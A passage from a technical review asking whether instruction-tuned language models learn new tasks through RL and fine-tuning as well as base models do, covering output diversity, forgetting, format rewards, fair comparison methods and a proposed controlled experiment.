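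Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of programming problems. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the model's correct answers there did become more alike. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers, so the results don't show whether the reasoning also became more alike.

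High accuracy can also reduce the number of mixed groups. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the Think model was right in 93% of attempts and the base model in 56%. If each model's chance of success were the same on every problem, 44% of the Think model's groups of eight would be mixed, compared with 99% of the base model's. The Think model would have less to learn from these problems mainly because it can already solve them, so harder problems would give it more to learn from.

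Part of the narrowing may depend on the chat template. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked 14 models to write a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also used mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. *The Price of Format* (2025) also treats the template as a trigger for uniform answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off the Think models' written reasoning restored almost no variety, but that is a different change from removing the template. Writing metaphors is very different from solving maths problems, so it's unclear whether RL on reasoning tasks would go better without the template.

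### How large is the difference before RL?

*Intern-S1* compared entropy when choosing between base and instruct weights. On a sample of the maths problems it used for RL, a base model had an entropy of 0.19 after SFT, while an instruct model had 0.15 after continual pre-training and SFT. The extra pre-training could have raised or lowered the instruct model's entropy, so the gap may not reflect the starting weights alone.

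The team considers this difference small. In its experience, adjusting the RL settings can often make up for such a gap, and the final performance is unlikely to be fundamentally different. It doesn't report RL runs from both models that would confirm this. But the gap is much smaller than the fall in entropy that Liu and colleagues measured after excessive SFT, though they used a different model and different problems.

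### How learning one problem can hurt another

RL itself can narrow what a model solves, whichever model it starts from. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, explain how this happens. An update on one problem also changes the model's answers to other problems. If a training answer has advantage $A$, a small update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of an answer to a different problem by about

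$$\eta\,K A.$$

Here $K$ is the dot product of the two answers' gradients. $K$ is positive when the same change to the weights makes both answers more likely. When it is negative, rewarding the first answer makes the second less likely, even if the second is also correct. The researchers call this negative interference.

The model also samples its own training answers, so RL reinforces whatever it already tends to produce. A correct solution with a probability of one in a thousand rarely appears in a group of samples, so it is rarely rewarded. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems often lower its probability. One model in the study could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so RL made it dominant, although code had worked better on one of the test sets.

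The results give little sign that this process harms instruct models more, as it might if they start with narrower outputs. On Math-500, GRPO raised pass@1 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 26.6% to 54.1% and lowered its pass@256 from 91.4% to 88.2%. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model, pass@1 rose from 59.7% to 80.4% and pass@256 fell from 96.0% to 92.8%. Both lost 3.2 points of pass@256. On Minerva, another maths benchmark, the base model's pass@256 fell by 6.3 points while the instruct model's rose by 1.5. The two models come from different families, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of instruction tuning, but the instruct model clearly had room to improve.

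Nguyen and colleagues reduced the narrowing by training only on problems that the model's most likely answer gets wrong, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's range of answers. For the Llama model, this gave a pass@1 of 52.1% and a pass@256 of 91.0% on Math-500. On Minerva, the method beat ordinary GRPO on both measures. The same starting weights gave different results depending on the training problems and the penalty, which we wouldn't expect if the model had a fixed loss of plasticity.

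### An instruct model that learned to combine searches

RL may add more to a model's abilities on agentic tasks than in maths. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with RL and concluded that it learned to solve problems its starting model couldn't. They call the starting model "base", but it is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the experiment shows what RL can add to an instruct model.

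The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film, then search for that person. The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO and another with SFT on the same 200 problems. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt:

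| Model | Solved at least once | Correct on a single attempt | Different search sequences in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77 | 36.3% | 40.1 |
| After SFT | 73 | – | 14.7 |
| After RL | 81 | 33.5% | 45.5 |

(The last column is an average per question.)

The RL agent solved five questions that the starting model didn't and lost one. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had made no difference. The starting model may also have been able to solve some of the five, since a question it gets right once in 100 attempts on average has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL mostly shifted probability towards strategies the model already had.

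The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. The RL agent solved nine of these questions that the SFT agent missed, and the SFT agent solved only one that the RL agent missed. A split like that would arise by luck about 2% of the time, though this doesn't account for differences between training runs. SFT had also cut the number of different search sequences by almost two-thirds. The 200 example trajectories came from the dataset's own annotations, so they may have taught one rigid way of searching.

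The last column is also evidence against the idea that instruction tuning makes an agent's behaviour too uniform for RL. The instruct model used 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at the same question, and its searches remained varied after RL. Instruct models look much less varied on maths questions, where 16 final answers may all be the same number.

### What instruction tuning erases

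An instruct model that has forgotten something useful would start a new task at a disadvantage, but it could still learn at a normal rate. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in nearly 30 pairs of models by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it. They also counted the reverse. Average scores hide most of these changes because gains and losses cancel out.

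On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model scores 70% before training and 80% after, on questions with four options. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, the 30% it got wrong imply that another 10% were lucky guesses. One in five answers is wrong after training, so about 2% of all questions should switch from right to wrong by chance alone. The researchers subtract this amount. The table shows what remained after instruction tuning, as a percentage of all questions:

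| Category | Qwen2.5 7B, lost | Qwen2.5 7B, gained | Qwen2.5 32B, lost | Qwen2.5 32B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with written answers | 2.6 | 18.7 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 |
| Other maths | 4.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Logic | 8.4 | 14.6 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
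| General knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| All questions | 8.2 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

All three models had a net gain in maths and logic and a net loss in general knowledge and culture. The culture category consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. Larger models mostly lost less. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the total loss fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, and the loss in logic fell from 10.9% to 4.6%. In general knowledge, however, the 3-billion-parameter model lost less (6.8%) than any larger one.

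Some of the losses may not be real. The researchers gave base models worked examples but gave instruct models only an instruction to reason step by step. They warn that an answer can seem lost only because the prompt failed to draw it out. With a plain chat prompt, base models specialised in coding seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they put their answers inside pieces of code. Most of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included examples.

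Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain why a base model does better on a new reasoning task, unless the task depends on facts. It also doesn't explain the search agents' results well. Lost facts should matter most when a model answers from memory, but the 14-billion-parameter base model that Jin and colleagues trained had a larger lead with a search engine than without one.

The same study gives good evidence that instruct models can still learn. Fine-tuning Qwen's 32-billion-parameter instruct model on s1.1, a small set of worked reasoning, raised its score on maths with written answers from about 33% to 64%. Only 3.9% of all questions went from right to wrong. Some of the gain may have come from skill the model already had, but a small amount of data was evidently enough to improve its performance.

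### A skill that came back after 100 examples

A score close to zero doesn't prove that training has erased a skill. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Its developers had trained Qwen3-32B with SFT on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then with RL. Before this training, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on a standard test of function calling. After the SFT, it scored 4.6%.

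Chung and colleagues then trained the model on examples in which it searches Lean's library of theorems before writing a proof. The original Qwen model had written the searches, and Goedel-Prover had written the proofs. After training on 100 such examples, the model's function-calling score was back to 83.8%, although the test used unrelated tools such as weather services and databases. Training on 18,000 examples gave a slightly lower score of 80.2%. The 100 examples were carefully chosen, and the model went through them 128 times, but that took only about 50 updates to the weights.

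A model learning function calling from scratch would probably keep improving between 100 and 18,000 examples, so the researchers conclude that the skill was suppressed rather than destroyed. That seems likely. But they didn't give the same 100 examples to a similar model that had never learned to call tools. If that model also reached 80%, the quick recovery would show only that function calling is easy to learn.

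The model didn't recover one part of the skill that the test also checks, which is not calling a tool when none of the available ones is relevant. Qwen3-32B did this correctly 80% of the time. The specialised model scored 96% because it hardly ever called anything. After the 100 examples, it scored 22%. None of those examples showed a case where no tool was needed, so the model had learned to call one whenever it could. With 18,000 examples, it still scored only 49%.

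Mixing the weights of the two models, which helped elsewhere, didn't solve the problem. As the mixture moved towards Qwen3-32B, tool calls returned but the proofs got worse. Retraining on the 100 examples did better on ProofNet, a set of 186 university-level problems. The model solved 25.8% of them within 32 attempts, up from 21.5%. For 36 of the 48 problems it solved, the proof used a theorem that the model had never produced without the search tool.

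Goedel-Prover is an extreme case of narrow training on a model that was already post-trained, so it is weak evidence of how much ordinary instruction tuning suppresses. But it suggests a way to tell suppression from loss of plasticity. A few examples should bring back most of a skill that is only suppressed, whereas if the weights have become hard to improve, even a skill the model once had should return slowly. Goedel-Prover had gone through far more SFT than most instruct models get in one subject, and it still changed within about 50 updates.

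### Format habits

An instruct model may also start a new task with habits from chat, such as a friendly opening, a certain length of answer or its own syntax for calling tools. If the task requires something else, even correct answers earn no reward until the model drops the habit. This explanation predicts an early gap that comes mostly from badly formatted answers and closes once the model learns the format, whereas loss of plasticity predicts a gap that persists among well-formatted answers.

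The most direct evidence concerns search agents, which have to use the right tags. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, extended the earlier search experiments by adding a reward for correct formatting. A correct, well-formatted answer still earns 1. A wrong answer in the right format earns a smaller amount $\lambda$, a correct answer in the wrong format earns $1-\lambda$, and anything else earns 0. They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. These are average scores on the same seven question sets as before:

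| Model size and algorithm | Base, no format reward | Base, format reward | Instruct, no format reward | Instruct, format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9 | 45.9 | 43.3 | 45.6 |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

In the earlier search results, the base model led in three rows without the format reward, and the instruct model led in the other three. With the format reward, the base model led in all six, by 0.3 to 6.4 points. Even when each model gets whichever reward suited it better, the base model leads by at least two points in every row. The instruct models' wins at 3 and 7 billion parameters therefore seem to have come largely from being better at the format. With the format reward, the 3-billion-parameter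 base model trained with PPO rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle, one of the multi-hop sets.

The format reward may also have helped GRPO learn from groups with no correct answers. Such a group would otherwise give no signal, but if only some of its answers are well formatted, the rewards still differ.

Only the 14-billion-parameter models fit the idea of a bad habit in the instruct model. At that size, the format reward raised the instruct model's score by more than two points with either algorithm, and the base model's lead with PPO almost disappeared. But the base model's score with PPO fell by two points, which a habit in the instruct model can't explain. With GRPO, both models improved by similar amounts. Each figure again seems to come from a single training run. Jin and colleagues explored different values of $\lambda$ in detail only on the 7-billion-parameter base model, so the value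 they chose may favour base models.

They also found that models specialised in reasoning made worse starting points for search agents than general-purpose ones. They attribute this to the specialised models following instructions less well early in training, so that few of their searches work. The kind of post-training a model has had may matter more than whether it has had any.

*SSRL* (2025) got a more even result. It trained models to search their own knowledge instead of using a search engine, and reports that a format reward helped both base and instruct models on every benchmark. Without that reward, answers grew much longer during training.

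When a base model improves a lot during RL, part of the gain may come from recovering ability it lost to an unsuitable prompt. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a base model, answers maths questions well when given only the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that putting the question inside a template could destroy much of this ability, which RL then rebuilt. With one template, RL on simple school problems nearly doubled the model's accuracy on harder ones. Such a large gain from easy problems suggests that the model was mostly recovering what it could already do.

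Researchers can't always use the same prompt for both kinds of model. *ReSearch* (2025), another project on search agents, gives its base model a plain template and puts its instruct model's instructions in a system message inside the usual chat markup. Any difference in the two models' results could therefore come from the prompts as well as the weights.

There is little direct evidence that chat habits slow an instruct model's later learning. The format reward mainly tests whether a model uses the right tags, and doesn't measure tone or usual answer length. Huang and colleagues' programming experiment, in which an instruct model learned far better from solutions close to its own style, suggests that style can matter a good deal in SFT. A better test for RL would be to train both models briefly on the required format, using examples with no useful reasoning, and then compare how much each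 improves during RL.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation could apply to the same result. The predictions below concern an instruct model that ends up behind its base model.

| Explanation | What would happen if it were correct | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of plasticity | The instruct model still levels off lower when its answers are varied and well formatted, and it also learns poorly from SFT | 32 passes of SFT reduced later gains from RL, but instruct models learned readily from SFT in several experiments |
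| Narrower outputs | The gap appears mainly in RL and shrinks when both models get equally mixed groups | Olmo 3 Instruct kept 34% of its base model's variety, but Intern-S1's two entropies were close and an instruct search agent stayed varied |
| Forgetting | The gap is largest on tasks that need the lost knowledge, and a few examples close much of it | Instruction tuning cost more in general knowledge than in maths or logic, and 100 examples restored most of Goedel-Prover's function calling |
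| Format habits | The gap appears early, mostly in badly formatted answers, and a format reward closes it | A format reward helped base models most at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the base models then led at every size |

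## How should the two kinds of model be compared?

A fair comparison has to separate how well a model already knows a task from how well it can learn the task. Researchers usually do this by giving both models the same training on the task before comparing their scores. In the largest set of such results, which covers 24 pairs of models, the base version scored slightly higher more often than not. But most of those tests called for short answers, and each produced a single score. To find out whether instruction tuning slows the learning of agentic tasks, an experiment would need to vary the instruction tuning itself and measure whole learning curves.

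### The same practice for every model

An instruct model may do well on a task simply because its training included many similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). The test questions need not appear in the training data, so this isn't cheating. They propose giving every model the same large amount of training on the task before testing it, an approach now known as train-before-test.

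The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. After adjusting for the computation used in pre-training, models released after November 2023 scored 19 points higher than older ones on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 600,000 maths examples, the gap shrank to half a point, because the older models had lagged only for lack of practice.

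They also checked that the method removes an advantage they had created on purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model on maths, which put the copies 22 points ahead of the originals. After both groups had the same further training, that lead shrank to 0.6 points.

The method depends on training the models until further training stops helping, and on using training examples that resemble the test. On the hardest competition problems, the gap between newer and older models fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points. The researchers suggest that their maths examples contained too little of the LaTeX notation those problems use.

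Train-before-test also compares only final scores, $S(N)$ for a large $N$. A model that learned the task from 100 examples could therefore get the same score as one that needed 50,000.

### Twenty-four pairs after equal training

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including 24 base models and their instruct versions. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, on up to 50,000 examples. They tried three learning rates and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. For instruct models, they also tried training with and without the chat template.

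Equal training brought the two versions of a model much closer in rank. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 14B ranked second of the 61 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and its instruct version ranked 24th. After fine-tuning, they ranked third and fourth.

The researchers don't discuss which version did better overall, but in their combined ranking across all 24 benchmarks, the base version ranks higher in 17 of the 24 pairs. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, and somewhat more often in practice, because models from the same family tend to behave alike. The differences are also small. In 13 pairs, the two versions are next to each other in the ranking. The largest gap is for Gemma 7B, whose base version ranks 16 places above its instruct version.

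So base models may have a small advantage after SFT, which the smaller comparisons described earlier mostly didn't find. The choice of template doesn't explain this advantage, because it gave the instruct models more chances at a good setting. But most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of language, knowledge or common sense, and only GSM8K requires a written multi-step solution. The researchers also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Full fine-tuning might give a different result.

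No obvious shortcut would avoid all this training. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model's ability to predict ordinary text was a good guide to its rank after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruct models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text but better at benchmarks, so comparing the two kinds of model on text prediction would be misleading.

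### One labelled example and a majority vote

SFT needs worked examples, and the choice of examples can matter more than the choice of model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its score on Math-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore replaced SFT with two short stages of RL, both using GRPO:

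1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer. It samples 32 answers at a time, and the correct ones earn a reward. This mostly teaches it the format.
2. The model then practises on the test questions, without their answers. It samples 32 answers to each question, and those that match the most common answer earn a reward. If 14 of the 32 answers are "12" and no other number comes up as often, the reward goes to "12", whether or not it is right.

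The model practises on the test questions but never sees the correct answers, so this is less like cheating than it may look. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of Math-500, and the models scored almost the same on that half as on the other. Using a different problem in the first stage changed the result by less than a point.

The first stage matters most on unfamiliar tasks. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, a small Qwen model that skipped this stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. It earned full rewards because its answers all agreed with one another, but only 25% of the diagnoses were correct.

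In previously published results on maths benchmarks, versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained with SFT or RL scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel put all of the models, including Qwen's own instruct version, through the two stages, the gap nearly vanished. However, DeepSeek's distilled models, which had learned by SFT on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Post-training can therefore add ability that the base model doesn't get from a little practice, but much of what looks like added ability is familiarity with the test.

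The 27-point figure is probably too high, because the scores before the two stages come from the models' original papers, which tested them in different ways. For example, the base version of one Llama model rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5% on Math-500, while a version trained by RL fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The fall suggests that the two tests differed or that the additional training did some harm.

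The method uses RL to equalise models, but base and instruct models may respond differently to RL. An instruct model whose answers are too alike would gain little from the second stage, so any remaining gap could come from the method itself. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming, where correct solutions rarely match word for word, and Wang and Heckel haven't tried the method on agents. It is a good way to check whether a lead on a familiar maths test is real, but it doesn't show which model learns a new task faster.

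### What a base model has already seen

The label "base" covers models with very different training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list several from late 2023 and 2024 whose developers brought pre-training closer to the tests:

- Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo had instruction data in their pre-training text.
- The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its pre-training data to look more like question answering.
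- The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of text partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

The practice has continued, at least in part, with Olmo 3. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of it a recent base model was trained on.

These choices can make a base model look already tuned. The researchers fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 task examples, then tested whether a classifier could tell them from newer, untuned base models using only each model's pre-training compute and score. On GSM8K, the classifier was right 52.5% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 73.9% without the fine-tuning.

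Comparing a recent base model with its instruct version therefore often means comparing a model trained on some instruction data with one trained on much more. If instruction tuning does reduce adaptability, the measured difference would be smaller than the full effect, so finding no gap between two released models is weak evidence that tuning does no harm.

Researchers can avoid the problem by pre-training their own model on text they choose. Several experiments described earlier, including those of Bansal and colleagues, did this, though with small models.

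### What to keep the same and what to tune separately

Both models should have the same tasks and the same grader, but a prompt or learning rate that suits one may handicap the other. Researchers should therefore try the same number of such settings on each model, keep the ones that score best on validation tasks, and leave those tasks out of the final test.

| What to control | How | Reason |
|---|---|---|
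| Family and size | Same | Models from different developers differ in much more than instruction tuning |
| Task examples | Same, with solutions from more than one source | Solutions in one model's own style can favour that model |
| Grader | Same, with some answers checked by hand | Changing the grader erased two base-model leads in Munjal and colleagues' tests |
| Computation | Same, counted in tokens as well as steps | A model that writes longer answers uses more computation at each RL step |
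| Prompt template | Best for each | A base model may do badly with chat markup, and an instruct model without it |
| Sampling settings | Best for each, with the same number of attempts | Near-identical attempts put the instruct models at a disadvantage in the same tests |
| Learning rate | Best for each | One rate can improve one model and damage another |
| Training runs | Several for each | A single run may be lucky or unlucky |

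The learning rate needs the most care. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found it to be by far the most important setting. At their standard rate, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of several newer models (Qwen 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two Olmo models), so they trained those models at a tenth of that rate. If they had used one rate throughout, they might have concluded that newer models are worse at learning. Training a base model and an instruct model at the same rate could lead to a similar mistake. The range of rates tested should be wide enough that the best one isn't at either end.

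Sampling settings can matter nearly as much. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models and found that changing only the temperature could move a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, could move it by up to eight. They recommend finding each model's best temperature and comparing the models at those settings.

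Many of the reported gains shrank when several published models were retested under one standard setup. The small model OpenRS3 scored 29.7% on a 2024 competition exam, compared with 46.7% in its original report. RL improved the Qwen2.5-Math base models, but they still often scored below the instruct versions. Qwen had trained the instruct versions on different data and probably for much longer, so the lower scores don't mean that the base models were less adaptable.

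Matching the settings doesn't make a comparison fair if the training software is faulty. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traces the weak SFT baselines mentioned earlier to two errors in widely used training programs. The first was in DeepSpeed, which many other programs rely on. To save memory, training programs split each batch of examples into pieces and add up the gradients from each piece. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradient from the first piece, so the model learned nothing from the rest of the batch.

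The second error was in how some programs averaged the loss. Suppose one piece has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1, but the faulty programs gave short answers far too much weight by averaging the two averages, which gives 1.5.

Fixing both errors raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0, and fixing the first accounted for most of the gain. Poor training settings lowered the score about as much. In software without the errors, the same model scored 48.3 when trained with a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large.

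Errors like these can also make a base model look less capable than it is. Earlier researchers had given Llama 3.1 8B a simplified prompt because it seemed unable to follow the full one. After SFT with the corrected software, the model followed the full prompt. Faulty SFT would probably hurt a base model more than an instruct model, because the base model has more to learn from SFT. One safeguard is to run the same SFT in two separate programs and check that the losses and scores agree.

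### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a base model and an instruct model each attempt 500 tasks once, and each solves about half. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/500}$, or 2.2 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference between them has to exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx 0.062,$$

or about 6 points, before we can distinguish it from luck at the usual 5% level. Many of the gaps reported in this field are smaller than that. On an exam with only 30 problems, the same calculation gives about 25 points.

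The two scores are rarely independent, though, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. Researchers can take advantage of this by comparing the models task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither solves, reveal nothing about which is better, so only the others count. Let $b$ be the share of the $n$ tasks that only the first model solves and $c$ the share that only the second solves. The difference in scores is $b-c$, and its standard error is

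$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the models agree on 400 of the 500 tasks, the base model alone solves 62 of the rest, and the instruct model alone solves 38. The base model leads by 24 tasks, or 4.8 points. That is less than the 6 points needed if the scores are treated as independent, but the paired formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so 3.9 points is enough. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Pairing only requires recording which tasks each model solved.

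Averaging over more attempts at each task also makes the comparison more reliable. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same trained models 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which tokens a model samples. On a 30-problem exam, accuracy varied by up to 15 points between runs. They recommend averaging at least 30 runs on a test that small.

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. If the same recipe gives scores with a standard deviation of two points across runs, the difference between two single runs has an additional standard error of 2.8 points. In the paired example, this would raise the required gap from 3.9 points to 6.8. With four training runs for each model, the required gap would be at most 4.8 points. RL probably needs more runs than SFT, because RL runs sometimes collapse or fail to improve.

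### Why one score isn't enough

One model can overtake another during training, so a comparison at a single point may depend on when the researchers stopped. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, show how much the full learning curve can add. They studied agents that learn while their weights stay fixed. After each round of games, an agent revises its notes, strategies and small programs, which it can use in later rounds. This "plasticity" is different from that of a network's weights, but the same way of measuring it would work for training too.

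In the harder of the two chess conditions, each agent learned from 16 games per round for 20 rounds, and the researchers tested it on separate games. Claude Fable 5 improved from 37.5% to 73.3%, averaged over the last five checkpoints, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from nearly zero to 36.9%. Fable's final score was much higher, but the two gained about the same amount. Averaged across chess, Go and Hex, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 of learning cost, compared with 57 for Fable.

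The last point on a curve can also be misleading. Claude Opus 5 became much better at Go, but at the final checkpoint it made an error in one of its own tools and its score dropped sharply. Testing it only at the start and the end would have missed most of what it had learned.

Dividing the gain by the cost has a weakness of its own, because the result depends on when the researchers stop. An agent that gains 30 points for its first $100 and nothing after that has gained 300 points per $1,000 at that stage, but only 100 per $1,000 once it has spent $300. Singh and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the scores,

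$$S(C)=S_0+A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h+C_{50}^h},$$

and measure efficiency up to the point where the curve has made 90% of its rise. Here $C$ is the cost so far, $S_0$ the starting score, $A$ the total rise and $C_{50}$ the cost at which half of the rise is complete. The exponent $h$ sets the curve's shape. With $h=1$, reaching 90% of the rise costs nine times as much as reaching half of it.

With the number of training examples in place of cost, the same formula would separate an instruct model's head start ($S_0$), its speed of learning (the half-way point) and its ceiling ($S_0+A$). People tend to treat these as one when they compare base and instruct models. The estimate of the ceiling means little unless the curve flattens out within the range of the data.

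The ranking of the agents also changed with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most efficient learner at board games, got slightly worse at NetHack, a long dungeon game. So one new task would not be enough to rank a base model and its instruct version in general.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Released models can't show whether instruction tuning itself causes a difference. Researchers could instead start from one open base model and do the tuning themselves, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues did. Olmo 3 7B would be a good choice because its data is public. Starting from the checkpoint before mid-training should keep earlier exposure to instruction data fairly low. Five versions would be enough for a first experiment:

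| Version | Training before the new task |
|---|---|
| Untouched | None |
| Light tuning | 10,000 instruction examples |
| Medium tuning | 100,000 instruction examples |
| Heavy tuning | 1 million instruction examples |
| Plain text | The content of the same 1 million examples, rewritten as ordinary passages |

The plain-text version is the control, needed because a heavily tuned model has learned new facts and methods and had more training, as well as learning to follow instructions. The control is trained on the same content, for as many tokens and at the same learning rates, but without the requests and replies. If the control adapts as well as the untouched model and the heavily tuned one does worse, the instruction format is the likely cause. If both do worse than the untouched model, the cause is more likely to be the content or the additional training, and any training of that length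 would probably have the same effect. Schulz's yoked experiment used the same idea on a much smaller scale.

The new task should be one that none of the models can have seen. For example, the researchers could invent a warehouse system with its own commands and a few rules that contradict the usual ones. The model would have to look up stock, move goods and recover from failed commands over 10 or 20 turns. A program could generate thousands of such tasks and check whether the warehouse ended up in the right state. Since results can depend on the task, it would be worth testing the models on a second invented system with different tools.

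Every version would first get the same few dozen very easy examples to teach the command format. In one half of the experiment, the researchers would then fine-tune each version on nested sets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 trajectories, much as in Kimi-Dev. In the other half, they would use RL, with the same tasks and the same number of attempts for each version. They would choose a learning rate for each version separately, repeat each final run four times, and test every version on the same 500 unseen tasks.

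If heavy tuning gives the highest score at the start but all five curves meet by 5,000 trajectories, then instruction tuning provides a head start and does no lasting harm. If more tuning leads to a lower ceiling in both halves, and the plain-text version does as well as the untouched one, that would be strong evidence that instruction tuning reduces the capacity to learn. A lower ceiling only in RL would suggest that the cause is answers that are too similar. Testing three amounts of tuning helps because a steady decline from light to heavy is harder to attribute to chance than a single gap.

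A sixth version could receive preference training and general RL after heavy tuning, as most released instruct models do. Without this version, the results would apply only to SFT.

RL would account for most of the cost. At the rates Lambert estimated for one 9-billion-parameter agent, four runs of each of the five versions on one task would occupy eight multi-GPU machines for 40 to 60 days and cost about $63,000 in sandboxes. Any search for the best learning rates would add to this. An invented warehouse is much simpler to simulate than a real software project, so the sandboxes would probably cost less.
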